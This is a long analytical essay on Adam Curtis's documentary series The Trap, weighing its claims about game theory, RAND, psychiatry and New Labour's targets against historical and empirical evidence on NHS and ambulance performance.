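# Adam Curtis's "The Trap" (2007): game theory, government targets and the model of people as calculating machines

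## The argument of the three films

*The Trap: What Happened to Our Dream of Freedom* is a documentary series by the British filmmaker Adam Curtis. BBC Two broadcast its three hour-long parts on 11, 18 and 25 March 2007. Curtis argues that a picture of people as selfish calculators spread from American nuclear strategy in the 1950s into psychiatry, economics and government, and that it left Western societies with a narrow idea of freedom and public services run on numerical targets.

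Curtis has made films for the BBC since the early 1980s, mostly from old footage in its archive, as Scarth recounts in *Adam Curtis' Spooky Carnival*. He narrates a continuous essay over quick montages of news film, drama and music, with occasional short interviews. *The Trap* completed a loose trilogy about the self, after *The Century of the Self* (2002), on Freud and public relations, and *The Power of Nightmares* (2004), on neoconservatives and militant Islamists. His work still attracts academic attention, and in November 2026 the University of Otago announced a study by Brett Nicholls in *Book to study Adam Curtis and political power* (2026). Curtis's style makes the argument hard to check while watching. A reviewer in the London Review of Books timed one passage of three sentences, narrated over more than a dozen shots, at 26 seconds, and complained that Curtis likes to say he has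 "shown" what he has often only asserted.

Curtis put the thesis most plainly in interviews. In Fitzpatrick's *Our anger is being ironed out of us* (2007), he said that the way people think about themselves, and the way their managers think about them, are "not part of a natural order". He said they belong to an ideology rooted in the Cold War, which encourages people to dwell on their private selves and discourages them from thinking collectively. Eight months later, in Orlowski's *Adam Curtis* (2007), he described modern government as an attempt to manage a system, one that "doesn't quite work" because it rests on "a limited view of human beings". Several newspaper reviewers had called him a conspiracy theorist, but he rejected the label in both interviews because, he said, nobody in the films plots anything.

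### The terms

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A Nash equilibrium, named after the American mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Suppose two states must each decide whether to arm. If neither arms, each scores 3. If both arm, each scores 1. If only one arms, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Whatever its rival does, a state scores one point more by arming, so both arm and end with 1 each. This is an equilibrium because neither can do better by disarming alone, although both would have preferred the 3 points they would have scored if neither had armed. Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided the players can choose their moves at random.

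Mathematicians developed and tested much of early game theory at RAND, an American research corporation founded to advise the US Air Force. The points in a game can stand for anything the players care about, so the mathematics does not assume any particular motive. The self-interest model adds the assumption that people calculate and pursue their own advantage, and Curtis mainly attacks this model. Public choice theory applies economic analysis to politics and treats politicians and officials as having interests of their own.

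### Film one: "F**k You Buddy"

The first film's title comes from a game that Nash helped to devise, in which a player can win only by betraying a partner. Curtis begins with RAND's strategists, who in his account treated the nuclear standoff as a game between two suspicious players, each watching the other and adjusting its strategy. They reasoned that the Soviet Union would hold back as long as it expected retaliation, and they took the absence of nuclear war as a sign that the theory was right.

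The rest of the series depends on Curtis's next step, his account of Nash's work. *Neolib Goes Neocon* (Holmes, 2007) quotes the narration as saying that Nash assumed all human behaviour "was exactly like that involved in the hostile, competitive world" of the standoff, and proved that a system of suspicion and selfishness could still settle into balance. Curtis turns this into a political promise that a society can have order without anyone in it needing to be good. The theorem is weak support for that promise, since the two states in the example above are also in balance. Curtis adds that Nash was suffering from paranoid schizophrenia, and that RAND's secretaries cooperated instead of betraying each other when the analysts tried the games on them.

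Curtis moves from strategy to the family. The Scottish psychiatrist R.D. Laing studied the relatives of his schizophrenic patients and, as Black (2007) retells it in *The Trap*, used techniques from Palo Alto in California to apply game theory to their interactions. Laing found resentment, manipulation and a struggle for advantage behind their kind words, which people don't expect in a family. He came to distrust institutions that claimed to act for other people's good, psychiatry above all, and the 1960s counterculture adopted his distrust. Holmes thinks the film misses much of what Laing, as a psychologist of hidden motives, was doing with game theory.

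The psychologist David Rosenhan, who had heard Laing speak in America, then tested psychiatric diagnosis by sending healthy people to mental hospitals to report hearing a voice that said "thud". The hospitals admitted them and diagnosed them with mental disorders. When Rosenhan warned staff to expect more impostors, they mistook genuine patients for fakes. Curtis argues that the episode destroyed the standing of a professional elite and pushed psychiatry towards measurement, because a list of symptoms does not depend on a doctor's judgement.

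The American economist James Buchanan applies the same distrust to politics. He asks Curtis in an interview what the "public interest" is supposed to be, and suggests that it amounts to the self-interest of the officials who run the government. He would rather organisations hired managers who want money than people motivated by public duty, whom he calls "zealots". Curtis pairs Buchanan with an old clip of the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek, in which an interviewer asks where altruism comes in and Hayek says that it doesn't. The economist Max Steuer defended Buchanan in Prospect's *Adam Curtis's paranoia* (2007), arguing that he was only treating politicians as human, much as Machiavelli and Adam Smith had done.

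By the 1970s, radicals on the left and economists on the right both believed that officials who spoke of duty were serving themselves, and Curtis presents Margaret Thatcher as the politician who acted on this belief. He also draws a direct link between nuclear strategy and her government, beyond the resemblance between ideas. According to Holmes's summary, Thatcher entrusted the reform of the National Health Service (NHS) in the late 1980s to Alain Enthoven, an economist who had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND.

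### Film two: "The Lonely Robot"

The film opens with psychiatry after Rosenhan. Researchers gave questionnaires to a very large random sample of Americans and had a computer score the answers. According to the series, over half the sample were scored as having some kind of mental disorder, and psychiatrists concluded that they had found a hidden epidemic. Diagnosis by checklist records symptoms but not causes, so grief or a bad marriage can look the same as an illness. Curtis argues that people began to check themselves against the lists without being forced to, decided they were abnormal and asked for the antidepressant Prozac, which made them steadier and more predictable. He told Orlowski that the disorders had become "a way of policing yourself".

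Biology then appears to confirm that people are machines. In archive clips, Richard Dawkins and John Maynard Smith explain evolution from the point of view of genes, with animals as the vehicles that genes use to copy themselves. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon had filmed a fight in a Yanomami village in the Amazon and argued that kinship explained which side people took. Curtis asks him whether the film crew's presence might have had an effect. Chagnon says no and ends the interview. The film also cites evidence that cells select and edit the parts of their DNA that they use, which Curtis treats as evidence against the view of people as machines. This inference is doubtful, since cells can regulate their genes whatever a person's character.

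The economic part of the film moves to Washington after the 1992 election. In Black's summary, Alan Greenspan, chair of the Federal Reserve, persuades Bill Clinton to drop his social programme and cut welfare, while leading financiers call the market a truer voting system than elections. The historian of economics Philip Mirowski explains the reasoning on screen, which is that if individuals are small information processors, the market is the best processor there is and democracy is a poor one. In narration that the London Review of Books quotes, Curtis says that "a simplified economic model of human beings" took over the idea of democracy, and that freedom came to mean only the ability to get what one wanted.

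In Britain, New Labour under Tony Blair inherited the model and, according to Curtis, applied it more thoroughly than the Conservatives had. It set organisations numerical performance targets, usually with rewards or penalties attached. Managers were free to choose how to meet their targets and could earn more by doing so. Curtis lists targets to cut world conflict by 6% and hunger in sub-Saharan Africa by 48%, along with an index of birdsong and another of the vibrancy of rural communities. Hospitals and police forces responded by gaming the system, meeting targets in ways that did not serve the targets' purpose. School league tables led richer parents to buy houses near the top schools, which raised prices and left poorer children with the schools at the bottom. Curtis closes with experiments in which only economists and psychopaths behaved as the self-interest model predicts.

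### Film three: "We Will Force You to Be Free"

The last film turns to political philosophy and Isaiah Berlin's essay "Two Concepts of Liberty". Berlin said in a 1962 television interview, transcribed in Wolfson College's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, that freedom has "a very great many senses". His essay distinguishes two of them. Negative liberty is freedom from coercion, and positive liberty is freedom to direct or fulfil oneself. Berlin feared that positive liberty could be used to justify coercion. If people have a true self with true interests, someone else may claim to know those interests better than they do and describe coercing them as setting them free. The Jacobins of the French Revolution reasoned this way, and their terror is the film's first example.

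Curtis traces positive liberty from Jean-Paul Sartre and Frantz Fanon, who held that violence could free the colonised from a sense of powerlessness, to the Algerian revolutionaries, Pol Pot's Cambodia and the Iranian revolution. Berlin preferred negative liberty but warned that it must never become an absolute, or its defenders would start to impose it. Curtis argues that they did. The neoconservatives around Ronald Reagan set out to spread democracy, by which they meant elections without redistribution of land or wealth, and their government backed rebels in Nicaragua who tortured and killed civilians.

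Russia is the longest case. Boris Yeltsin's government followed the advice of the American economist Jeffrey Sachs and freed the economy all at once, a policy known as shock therapy. Prices soared. Citizens received vouchers for shares in state industries and sold them for cash to the future oligarchs. Yeltsin sent troops against a rebellious parliament, the state defaulted in 1998, and Russians accepted order under Vladimir Putin at the expense of their liberties. Curtis sees the same treatment in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, when the occupiers privatised the economy and dismissed the officials of the ruling Baath party. Blair had written to Berlin in 1997 about what the left still stood for, but Berlin was dying and did not reply. By the end of the film, Blair is restricting liberty at home in the name of defending it. In the closing narration, which Holmes quotes, Curtis says Berlin was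 wrong because some efforts to improve the world do not end in tyranny.

This film drew the sharpest replies. In his review, *The Trap* (2007), the liberal blogger Tom Papworth objected that the Russian section compresses events that were years apart and omits the fall in commodity prices, the Asian financial crisis, the Chechen war and the better results of liberalisation in much of Eastern Europe. These omissions most weaken Curtis's argument that free markets led to the 1998 default and then to Putin. They matter less to the early part of his story, since the price rises and voucher sales came first. On Iraq, Papworth pointed out that the purge of Baathists had a precedent in the denazification of Germany, so it need not have come from a liberal distrust of officials. Another blog post, *Adam Curtis and Isaiah Berlin* (2007), called it "simply bizarre" to describe Blair as a believer in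 negative liberty. That objection seems right, since a prime minister who thought it the West's destiny to spread freedom looks more like a believer in positive liberty.

The film's argument against Berlin is weaker. In a concluding post, also titled *The Trap* (2007), Papworth complained that every example of positive liberty in the film ends in tyranny, yet Curtis then recommends positive liberty. A reader replied that Curtis rejects both kinds and wants another way forward. Even so, Curtis seems to argue in his closing sentence against a view Berlin did not hold. By Papworth's account, Berlin warned about people who believe in a single ideal future and will therefore do anything to reach it. The warning does not cover reformers without that belief, so their successes do not refute it. The film's treatment of the neoconservatives supports Berlin, because they are an example of the danger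 he described in his condition about absolutes.

In a 2007 post on an LSE blog, Charles Beckett said he enjoyed the series but hoped for a sequel in which Curtis would explain his own positive idea of freedom. Black's defence is that the three hours of television were meant to start a debate, not to supply a plan of action. That would be a fair answer if the films only diagnosed a problem, but Curtis ends them by telling viewers to rediscover positive freedom and doesn't make clear what they should look for.

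### What evidence could test

Curtis told Orlowski that the series was "a straight history of ideas", but it contains more than history. He traces the self-interest model to the Cold War and claims that it spread from there to psychiatry, economics and government. He also argues that governments and professions imposed the model on people even though it was false of them, and that managing people by it produced perverse results.

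Curtis's history of the ideas and his claim that targets failed could each be true without the other. Targets might have failed in British hospitals even if no official had ever heard of Nash. Errors in Curtis's account of game theory would not settle whether either claim is true. Jennings (2007) argues in *Paradise Mislaid* that ideas can gain influence even when the people who use them have misunderstood them.

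Curtis's own example, the health service, shows how easily the claims run together. In the interview with Fitzpatrick, he said the government had assumed that doctors and nurses would do more work for more money, and was shocked when productivity did not rise accordingly after a pay rise. Nearly all of them, Curtis said, were already working as hard as they could. In November he offered Orlowski "the behaviour of people in the NHS" as a very good example of a system that doesn't quite work, and the published text adds in brackets that he meant their response to targets. The hard-working staff are evidence that people are less selfish than the model implies, whereas managers who fiddle their waiting times to earn a bonus are behaving roughly as it predicts. Curtis could answer that managers learned this from the targets, in which case the model was false when the government adopted it and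 became truer afterwards.

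## Whether the history of ideas is right

Curtis told Fitzpatrick that he was trying to show "the common roots" of ideas now found in management, genetics and psychology, and he placed those roots in the Cold War. This is true only if people carried the ideas from one field to the next, so a resemblance between the ideas is not enough to support it.

In Prospect, Steuer reads Curtis as believing that the mere suggestion of self-interest in politics turned dedicated public servants selfish, and replies that academics "do not have such power". Paul Myerscough, in the London Review of Books, is more sympathetic. He finds it plausible that the idea of freedom moved towards self-interest in the later twentieth century, but says Curtis can't demonstrate it "by hopping between the sciences as if they'd spontaneously converged". He would have preferred a series that followed one idea, such as the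 selfish gene, through its effects on the wider culture.

The series' defenders concede that it has faults. Bill Blackwater, reviewing the series in *The Trap*, accepted that it was probably naïve, manipulative and incoherent "in varying degrees", but still called it profound and right. Fitzpatrick thought some of the arguments were underdeveloped and some connections glib. He also worried that Curtis overstates how much an idea's first appearance shapes its later development, which is close to Myerscough's complaint.

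The dispute about conspiracy is easier to settle. *Games with No Winners*, in Three Monkeys Online, called the first film "the thinking person's conspiracy theory", and Steuer wrote of "a conspiracy of evil thinkers". Curtis's answer, that nobody in the films plots anything, seems right. But a plot would explain how one idea turned up in psychiatry, biology and Whitehall. Without one, he needs evidence of influence, such as who read whom and whose paper reached which minister.

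### Game theory without selfishness

Steuer also argues that Curtis misunderstands game theory, which is not advice to treat life as a contest. Simple arithmetic supports him. The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as the two states' decision about whether to arm, but the players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Two selfish players both defect, for the same reason that both states armed, and get 1 each.

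*Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* uses the game to explain how bad things can happen to societies of rational people. Economists who teach it this way teach nearly the opposite of the political promise Curtis draws from Nash.

Now suppose that each player also cares about the other, and adds *w* times the other's payoff to their own. A *w* of 0 is complete selfishness. At a *w* of 1, the other player's points count as much as one's own. Each choice is then worth the following to the player who makes it:

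| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3*w* | 5*w* |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + *w* |

Cooperating with a cooperator is better than defecting when 3 + 3*w* is more than 5, or *w* exceeds 2/3. Cooperating with a defector is better when 5*w* is more than 1 + *w*, or *w* exceeds 1/4. Above 2/3, cooperation is the best choice whatever the other player does, and mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. Between 1/4 and 2/3, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Nash's theorem covers all these players, including the generous ones, because any assumption of selfishness is made in choosing the payoffs.

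In *Prisoners of Reason*, S.M. Amadae argues that non-cooperative game theory, the branch in which players cannot make binding agreements, codifies a political theory of life as ceaseless struggle, and that rational choice "justifies ends irrespective of means". A higher *w* does not fully answer this criticism, because a player with a *w* of 1 is generous but still judges every choice by the scores it leads to. Some people keep a promise because they made it, even when breaking it would raise the total score, and the table leaves out that reason. A theorist could add a payoff for keeping promises, but if theorists may add a payoff for whatever a person turns out to do, the model no longer predicts much.

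Theorists also choose which game to treat as typical of social life. *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015), a chapter of Amadae's book, charts a fairly steady rise in the use of that phrase between 1960 and 1995. Nash's proof did not require social scientists to favour that game. Curtis would have had a stronger argument if he had criticised their habit of using it.

### What happened at RAND

The dates don't fit Curtis's portrait of Nash well. Nash finished his doctoral thesis on non-cooperative games in 1950 and began to show signs of mental illness in 1959, when he was 30. In the film, an older Nash acknowledges that he had held paranoid views of other people, but this admission, made decades later, doesn't show that he held them in 1950. An earlier illness wouldn't affect the theorem anyway, since other mathematicians can check the proof.

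Roth's *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993) describes an experiment that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at RAND in January 1950. Two people played an early prisoner's dilemma a hundred times for pennies and could communicate only through their choices. Playing the Nash equilibrium throughout would have earned one of them nothing and the other 50 cents, while steady cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They made 40 and 65 cents, which together was 55 cents more than they would have earned at equilibrium and 45 cents less than they would have earned by cooperating throughout. Dresher and Flood took this as evidence against the hypothesis that people tend to choose equilibrium strategies.

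Nash objected that a hundred rounds amount to one long game, in which each player can react to what the other has done. Each might cooperate until the other defects, then defect in every later round. He said these strategies are very close to an equilibrium over a hundred rounds, and are an exact equilibrium if nobody knows when the game will stop. He was struck by how little the players had earned, and wrote, "One would have thought them more rational." This is hard to reconcile with the film's portrayal of Nash, since he is complaining that the players cooperated too little.

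The secretaries are Curtis's favourite counterexample. He told Fitzpatrick that they are "the ghost that haunts the system", and dated their game to 1956. But the passage people usually quote comes from Flood's RAND memorandum RM-789-1, *Some Experimental Games*, dated 20 June 1952, and concerns one bargaining game between two secretaries. One of them could take a fixed sum for herself, or the two could have a larger sum if they agreed to share it. In the theoretical solution, the secretary with the fixed offer gets that amount plus half the gain from agreeing, and her colleague gets the other half. If the fixed sum were $10 and the shared sum $20, she would get $15 and her colleague $5.

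The secretaries split everything evenly, which in this example would mean $10 each. When Flood asked, he learned that they had come in with "the prior agreement to share all proceeds equally". Paul Ormerod leaves out the agreement in *These agents aren't rational* (Times Higher Education, 2003), where the secretaries simply appeal to fairness.

The episode is weak evidence for the film's claim that RAND's secretaries refused to behave selfishly. The theory predicted that they would make a deal, not that they would betray each other, and they did make one, though with different shares than predicted. Two selfish people might also agree in advance to an even split if neither knew who would get the fixed offer. The episode does show that people bring friendships and promises into a laboratory.

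According to the film, the analysts kept their faith in the theory and decided that the secretaries were unsuitable subjects. The researchers' own papers suggest otherwise:

- Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, reported six experiments and proposed adding a "split-the-difference principle" to the usual theory.
- In another pilot, which Flood (1952), in *Testing Organization Theories*, described, he was one of the two subjects himself and felt that the pair should be able to "communicate and cooperate" to increase their returns.
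- Nash, John Milnor and two colleagues found mixed support for the theory in games with several players. By Roth's account, they advised later experimenters to use lopsided games, in which there would be no obviously fair way to divide the money.

*Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015) quotes Sylvia Nasar's biography of Nash, *A Beautiful Mind*, as saying that the results "undermined whatever confidence they still had in the subject". Milnor lost interest in mathematical models of social interaction altogether. This supports Curtis's claim that people do not behave like the model, but it damages his account of RAND, because some of the people who ran the tests there had noticed the same thing by the early 1950s.

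### The scholarly versions

In *Machine Dreams*, Philip Mirowski, whom Curtis interviews, had already put forward the thesis that military problems and money shaped modern economics. Healy (2002), in *Philip Mirowski's Machine Dreams*, calls the story fascinating, and Ormerod counts well over 1,000 references in the book and material from more than 20 archives.

Mirowski also handles the theme of paranoia better than the film does. In a passage quoted in Pilkington's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (2012), Mirowski describes the paranoid person's "hyperactive simulation of the thought processes of the Other". This is an analogy between two styles of reasoning, so it doesn't depend on when Nash fell ill. In Ormerod's summary, Mirowski argues that economists stopped studying perfectly rational agents and began to study people as processors of information. Selfishness is not his main subject,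 and a processor of information can be generous, so his work supports the claim of a Cold War origin much better than the claim that the self-interest model spread.

Other historians find less unity. Weintraub's *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality* (2016) reviews two recent histories, including *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* by Paul Erickson and colleagues, who conclude that the Cold War rationalists were never as unified as a school. They shared the assumption that rationality could be written down as rules and applied without anyone's judgement. As Cold War tensions eased and funding ran out, the debate split into separate academic specialties whose members mostly talked to their own peers. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Cold War Rationality*, which describes the working group behind the book, places the episode in the United States between 1945 and the early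 1980s.

Those dates are a problem for Curtis, because much of his story takes place in Britain under New Labour, after 1997. Ideas can outlive the programme that produced them, but he then has to name the people who took them to London. He has a stronger case that the fields shared an assumption. A checklist of psychiatric symptoms contains no theory of selfishness, but it replaces a doctor's judgement with a rule, as a numerical target replaces a manager's. Distrust of judgement seems more likely than selfishness to be the common root, although a shared assumption does not by itself show that one field took it from another.

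### Laing and Rosenhan

The films connect game theory to psychiatry through Laing. His clearest debt to this way of thinking is in *Interpersonal Perception* (1966), which he wrote with Herbert Phillipson and A. Russell Lee. They gave couples a questionnaire on 60 issues. Each partner gave their own view, guessed the other's view, and guessed what the other thought their view was. Nuclear strategists make the same kind of nested guesses about an enemy. But the questionnaire has no payoffs and no equilibrium, and it was designed to find misunderstandings, which loving couples have too. Laing seems to have taken from game theory a way of setting out what people believe about each other's beliefs, which was not enough to support his bleak view of families.

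The next step is weaker still, because the film connects Rosenhan to game theory only by saying that he had heard Laing speak. Later research has also undermined Rosenhan's study. The journalist Susannah Cahalan, in *The Great Pretender* (2019), found his own hospital notes from the experiment. According to the notes, he described much more than a voice saying "thud", including thoughts of suicide, so the doctors had better reason to admit him than he let readers believe. Cahalan could trace only two of the other volunteers, and Rosenhan had dropped one of them, who had liked the hospital, from the published results. She suspects he invented some of the rest. The sociologist Andrew Scull went further in the journal *History of Psychiatry* in 2023 and called the study a successful scientific fraud.

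A fraudulent study can still change a profession, so none of this refutes Curtis's claim that Rosenhan pushed psychiatrists towards measurement. The chronology is a bigger problem for the claim, because John Feighner and colleagues at Washington University in St Louis published explicit symptom criteria for psychiatric diagnoses in 1972, a year before Rosenhan's article. The move to checklists had begun without Rosenhan, though he probably made it easier to promote.

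### Enthoven and the health service

Alain Enthoven is perhaps the firmest link in Curtis's history, because he himself went from RAND to British policy. He left RAND in 1960, after four years, and then joined the Pentagon under Robert McNamara, where he compared weapons programmes by cost and effectiveness. By the 1980s he was a health economist at Stanford. In 1985 the Nuffield Provincial Hospitals Trust, a British charity, published his *Reflections on the Management of the National Health Service*.

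Enthoven argued that the NHS gave its managers little reason to be efficient, because a hospital that treated more patients did not receive a matching increase in money. He proposed an internal market, in which local health authorities would hold a budget for their residents and could buy treatment from one another or from private hospitals. The government's 1989 white paper *Working for Patients* adopted the general idea, and from 1991 the NHS separated the bodies that bought care from the hospitals that provided it.

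So the influence was real but smaller than the films suggest. Thatcher chaired the ministerial review herself in 1988, three years after Enthoven's paper, rather than entrusting the reform to him, as Holmes's summary of the film says she did. The final scheme also differed from his. It is unclear how much of the paper came from RAND. Enthoven kept the RAND analysts' habit of comparing costs and results, but his case for the internal market does not depend on Nash's ideas, and an economist with no military past could have made it. He also proposed a market, not the numerical targets that Curtis attacks in the second film. Those came mainly from New Labour a decade later, and Enthoven's career does not explain them.

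### Whether the model makes people selfish

Curtis doesn't need all of these links if the self-interest model changes the people who learn it. Steuer finds that effect absurd, and economics students offer a way to test it because they study the model for years.

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published the best-known early study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 1993. They had Cornell undergraduates play a prisoner's dilemma confidentially for real money. Economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%, but selfish students may be more likely to choose economics. Among students in other subjects, those closer to graduation cooperated more, while among economics majors there was hardly any such difference. Frank and his colleagues took this as a sign that the training mattered. The evidence is only suggestive, because they compared different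 students in different years of study rather than following the same ones.

Daniele Girardi and colleagues dealt with this problem more directly in the *Southern Economic Journal* in 2024. They measured students at the start and end of a semester, using experimental games and questions about how selfish other people are. They compared the change among students on four intermediate microeconomics courses with the change among those on a course outside economics, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between the kinds of people who choose each subject. They found no discernible effect on the students' selfishness or on their beliefs about other people's selfishness, whatever the content of the course.

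This is the better evidence, and it favours Steuer. It should lower confidence in any version of Curtis's argument in which people become selfish by hearing a theory. But a semester is short, and nobody paid these students to act on what they learned, whereas a manager whose bonus depends on a target has a reason to calculate.

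## What targets did in British public services, and why

From 2001, English hospital managers had a strong reason to calculate how to meet government targets. The Treasury had begun in 1998 to attach performance targets to the money it gave each government department. In 2001 Tony Blair set up a unit to monitor the most important targets on his behalf, and the Department of Health began to publish annual star ratings, first for hospitals and later for all NHS organisations, known as trusts.

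A rating system combined about 50 targets and indicators into one score for each NHS trust, from zero to three stars. A few key targets counted most. Trusts with three stars won more freedom from central control. The health secretary called the first 12 hospitals to get no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

The health think tank The King's Fund points out in *Have targets improved NHS performance?* that the Conservatives had already set targets in the 1990s, including a two-year limit on waits for non-emergency surgery. Labour set many more and enforced them more strictly.

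### The film's examples of gaming

Curtis says that some hospitals employed a "hello nurse", whose only job was to greet new arrivals so that the hospital could count them as seen. The practice is older than New Labour's targets. According to Parliament's official record, Hansard (1993), NHS managers were already collecting the percentage of emergency patients "seen and assessed" within five minutes, for use in league tables. In July 1996, an MP asked the government to make sure that hospitals did not hire nurses solely to greet patients within five minutes (Hansard, 1996). Without denying that this happened, the minister replied that hospitals had assessed 94% of patients in time, and that he was revising the standard because many clinicians wanted it to fit medical practice better.

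The trolleys support Curtis's argument better. Inspectors reported in 2002 that a trust in Surrey and Sussex had put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds, which helped it meet a 12-hour limit on waits for admission.

Curtis says that Lothian and Borders Police recorded dozens of offences as "suspicious occurrences" to keep them out of the crime figures. This is an odd example, because the force was Scottish and the Scottish government had been responsible for policing since 1999. England and Wales provide better evidence of under-recording. In 2014 the police inspectorate estimated that forces there failed to record about 19% of the crimes reported to them, although it blamed workload and poor supervision as well as pressure from targets.

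### What a met target can hide

The fullest early study of gaming in the NHS is *What's measured is what matters* (2006), by Bevan, a management scientist, and Hood, a political scientist. They argue that government by targets depends on assuming both that the part of performance officials can measure is an adequate proxy for goals that are hard to measure, and that gaming will stay rare.

The second assumption is awkward for Curtis's argument. Bevan and Hood say it holds if most staff are honest and stay honest under targets, or if the measures cover so much of the work that gaming does little harm. A government that really believed its managers were selfish calculators would have checked their figures, but much of the data came from the trusts under assessment, and nobody audited it systematically.

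When a trust reports that it has met its targets, ministers cannot tell which of four things has happened:

- The trust is doing well at everything, including the work that nobody measures.
- It is doing well on the measured work at the expense of something else. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.
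- The figures are accurate, but staff achieved them in a way that defeats the purpose. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, and those ambulances could not answer other calls.
- The trust missed the target and concealed it. In 2001 the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, found that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of this was junior staff following incorrect procedures, and some looked deliberate.

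In the studies Bevan and Hood collected, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. Bevan and Hood gave no overall estimate because most of the evidence had come to light by chance. Officially, 96% of emergency patients in 2004/05 spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but a 19-point gap is large for such errors to explain.

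Bevan and Hood connect these problems to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it is used as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, first stated the law in a 1975 conference paper on monetary policy, though Bevan and Hood cite a 1984 book and link it to the money supply targets of the 1980s. Goodhart was writing about the relationship between money and interest rates. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it to control something.

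### Shorter waits and fewer deaths

Curtis says little in the film about what the targets achieved. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but by spring 2004 only 5.3% did. The National Audit Office (2004) credited this largely to better working practices and local investment within the departments. Waits for planned treatment fell too. In March 2003, almost nobody on the waiting list in England had been waiting more than a year for admission to hospital, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

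It is harder to show that shorter waits made patients healthier. The four-hour target applied to every English hospital, and there are no systematic records of waiting times from before 2004, so researchers cannot directly compare patients with and without the target. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, instead studied the cluster of departures just before the limit. More than 10% of patients left the department in the last ten minutes before four hours. The researchers estimated the smooth curve that waiting times would have followed without a target and compared it with the real one. By this estimate, the target cut affected patients' time in the department by an average of 21 minutes, or 8%, and by 59 minutes for those it moved from one side of the four-hour mark to the other.

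Estimating the target's effect on deaths took a further step. If hospitals had hurried their healthiest patients out first, the death rate among those leaving just before four hours would have fallen simply because that group was healthier. Gruber and his colleagues assumed that hospitals had not selected patients this way, calculated the death rate expected from the new mix of patients, and attributed the remaining difference to the target. The patients who were hurried out looked much like the others on the characteristics the researchers could check, which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

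They found that the target reduced deaths within 30 days by 14% among affected patients. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), published by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, describes the same study but gives a fall from 9% to 8.7% in the share who died within a year. That is a reduction of about 3%, which is also the paper's one-year figure. The 30-day percentage is larger because far fewer patients die in the first 30 days, so a similar number of avoided deaths is a much larger proportion of the total. If the drop at 30 days was 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points, a 14% reduction implies that between 2% and 3% of these patients would otherwise have died by then. The institute puts the overall effect at about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

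The target also distorted medical decisions. Hospital admissions rose by about 12%, and doctors seem to have admitted many of these patients mainly to meet the target, since the patients received little treatment afterwards. The average cost per affected patient rose by £95, or 5%. Deaths fell most among patients whose waits had shortened most, especially those with sepsis or strokes, and extra admissions made no visible difference to deaths. The researchers accept in their VoxEU summary that this last comparison is suggestive and does not establish the cause.

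Other researchers found less benefit. Peter Jones and Karen Schimanski reviewed the earlier evidence in *Emergency Medicine Australasia* in 2010 and found no consistent improvement in care and large differences between hospitals. Ellen Weber and colleagues reported in the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in 2012 that the quality of care had changed little in a sample of English departments. It is hard to separate a target's effect from that of the money and staff that arrive with it in before-and-after studies like these, which can also easily miss a change of a fraction of a percentage point. Jones later co-led a study of New Zealand's six-hour target, which the Health Research Council of New Zealand says was associated with hundreds fewer deaths.

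On balance, the four-hour target probably saved lives while hospitals were more or less meeting it. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the estimate comes from one study and depends on an assumption about which patients hospitals hurried. The researchers could check that assumption only against the patient characteristics in their data.

### The same target with and without sanctions

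Ambulance services offer a cleaner test of whether the penalties mattered. All four UK countries adopted the same target, to respond within eight minutes to 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening, but only England publicly shamed services that missed it. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compared the results.

In 2000–01, before star ratings applied to ambulance services, three English ambulance trusts met the target. Four years later, 26 out of 31 did. Wales had the same target and the same deadline of 2001, but its service never reached 60% on average. After missing the target, Wales lowered it to 65% and then to 60%. Money does not explain the difference, since the Welsh service spent more per head than rural English services but did worse. The comparison with Scotland and Northern Ireland is weaker because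 their deadlines were several years later.

Less urgent calls also allow a comparison within England. Star ratings included no eight-minute target for these calls. Only one trust reached 75% of them in eight minutes at the start of the period, and still only one did at the end.

Some of the English success was false. Hamblin's analysis of response times found suspicious patterns in about a third of trusts, including a spike in calls recorded at exactly eight minutes, which suggested that staff had altered slower times. In the worst cases, these alterations would have raised a trust's performance by at most 6%, but some reported gains were as large as 20%. A bigger worry is that trusts decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening, and the proportion varied fivefold between them. Bevan and Hamblin still conclude that the sanctions produced real improvement, which seems right, although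 they could not separate the effects of public shame and the fear of losing one's job. It is also unclear how many lives the faster responses saved.

### Why people gamed the targets

Perhaps staff were selfish all along, as Buchanan suggests of officials in the first film. If so, service should have been mediocre before the targets and improved only where there was a penalty, and staff should have cheated wherever that was easier than doing the work. The ambulance figures fit the first two predictions fairly well but the third less well, because altered records account for only part of the gains. Selfishness also makes it harder to explain cases such as St George's hospital in London, which twice drew attention to failures in its own heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work before the government stepped in.

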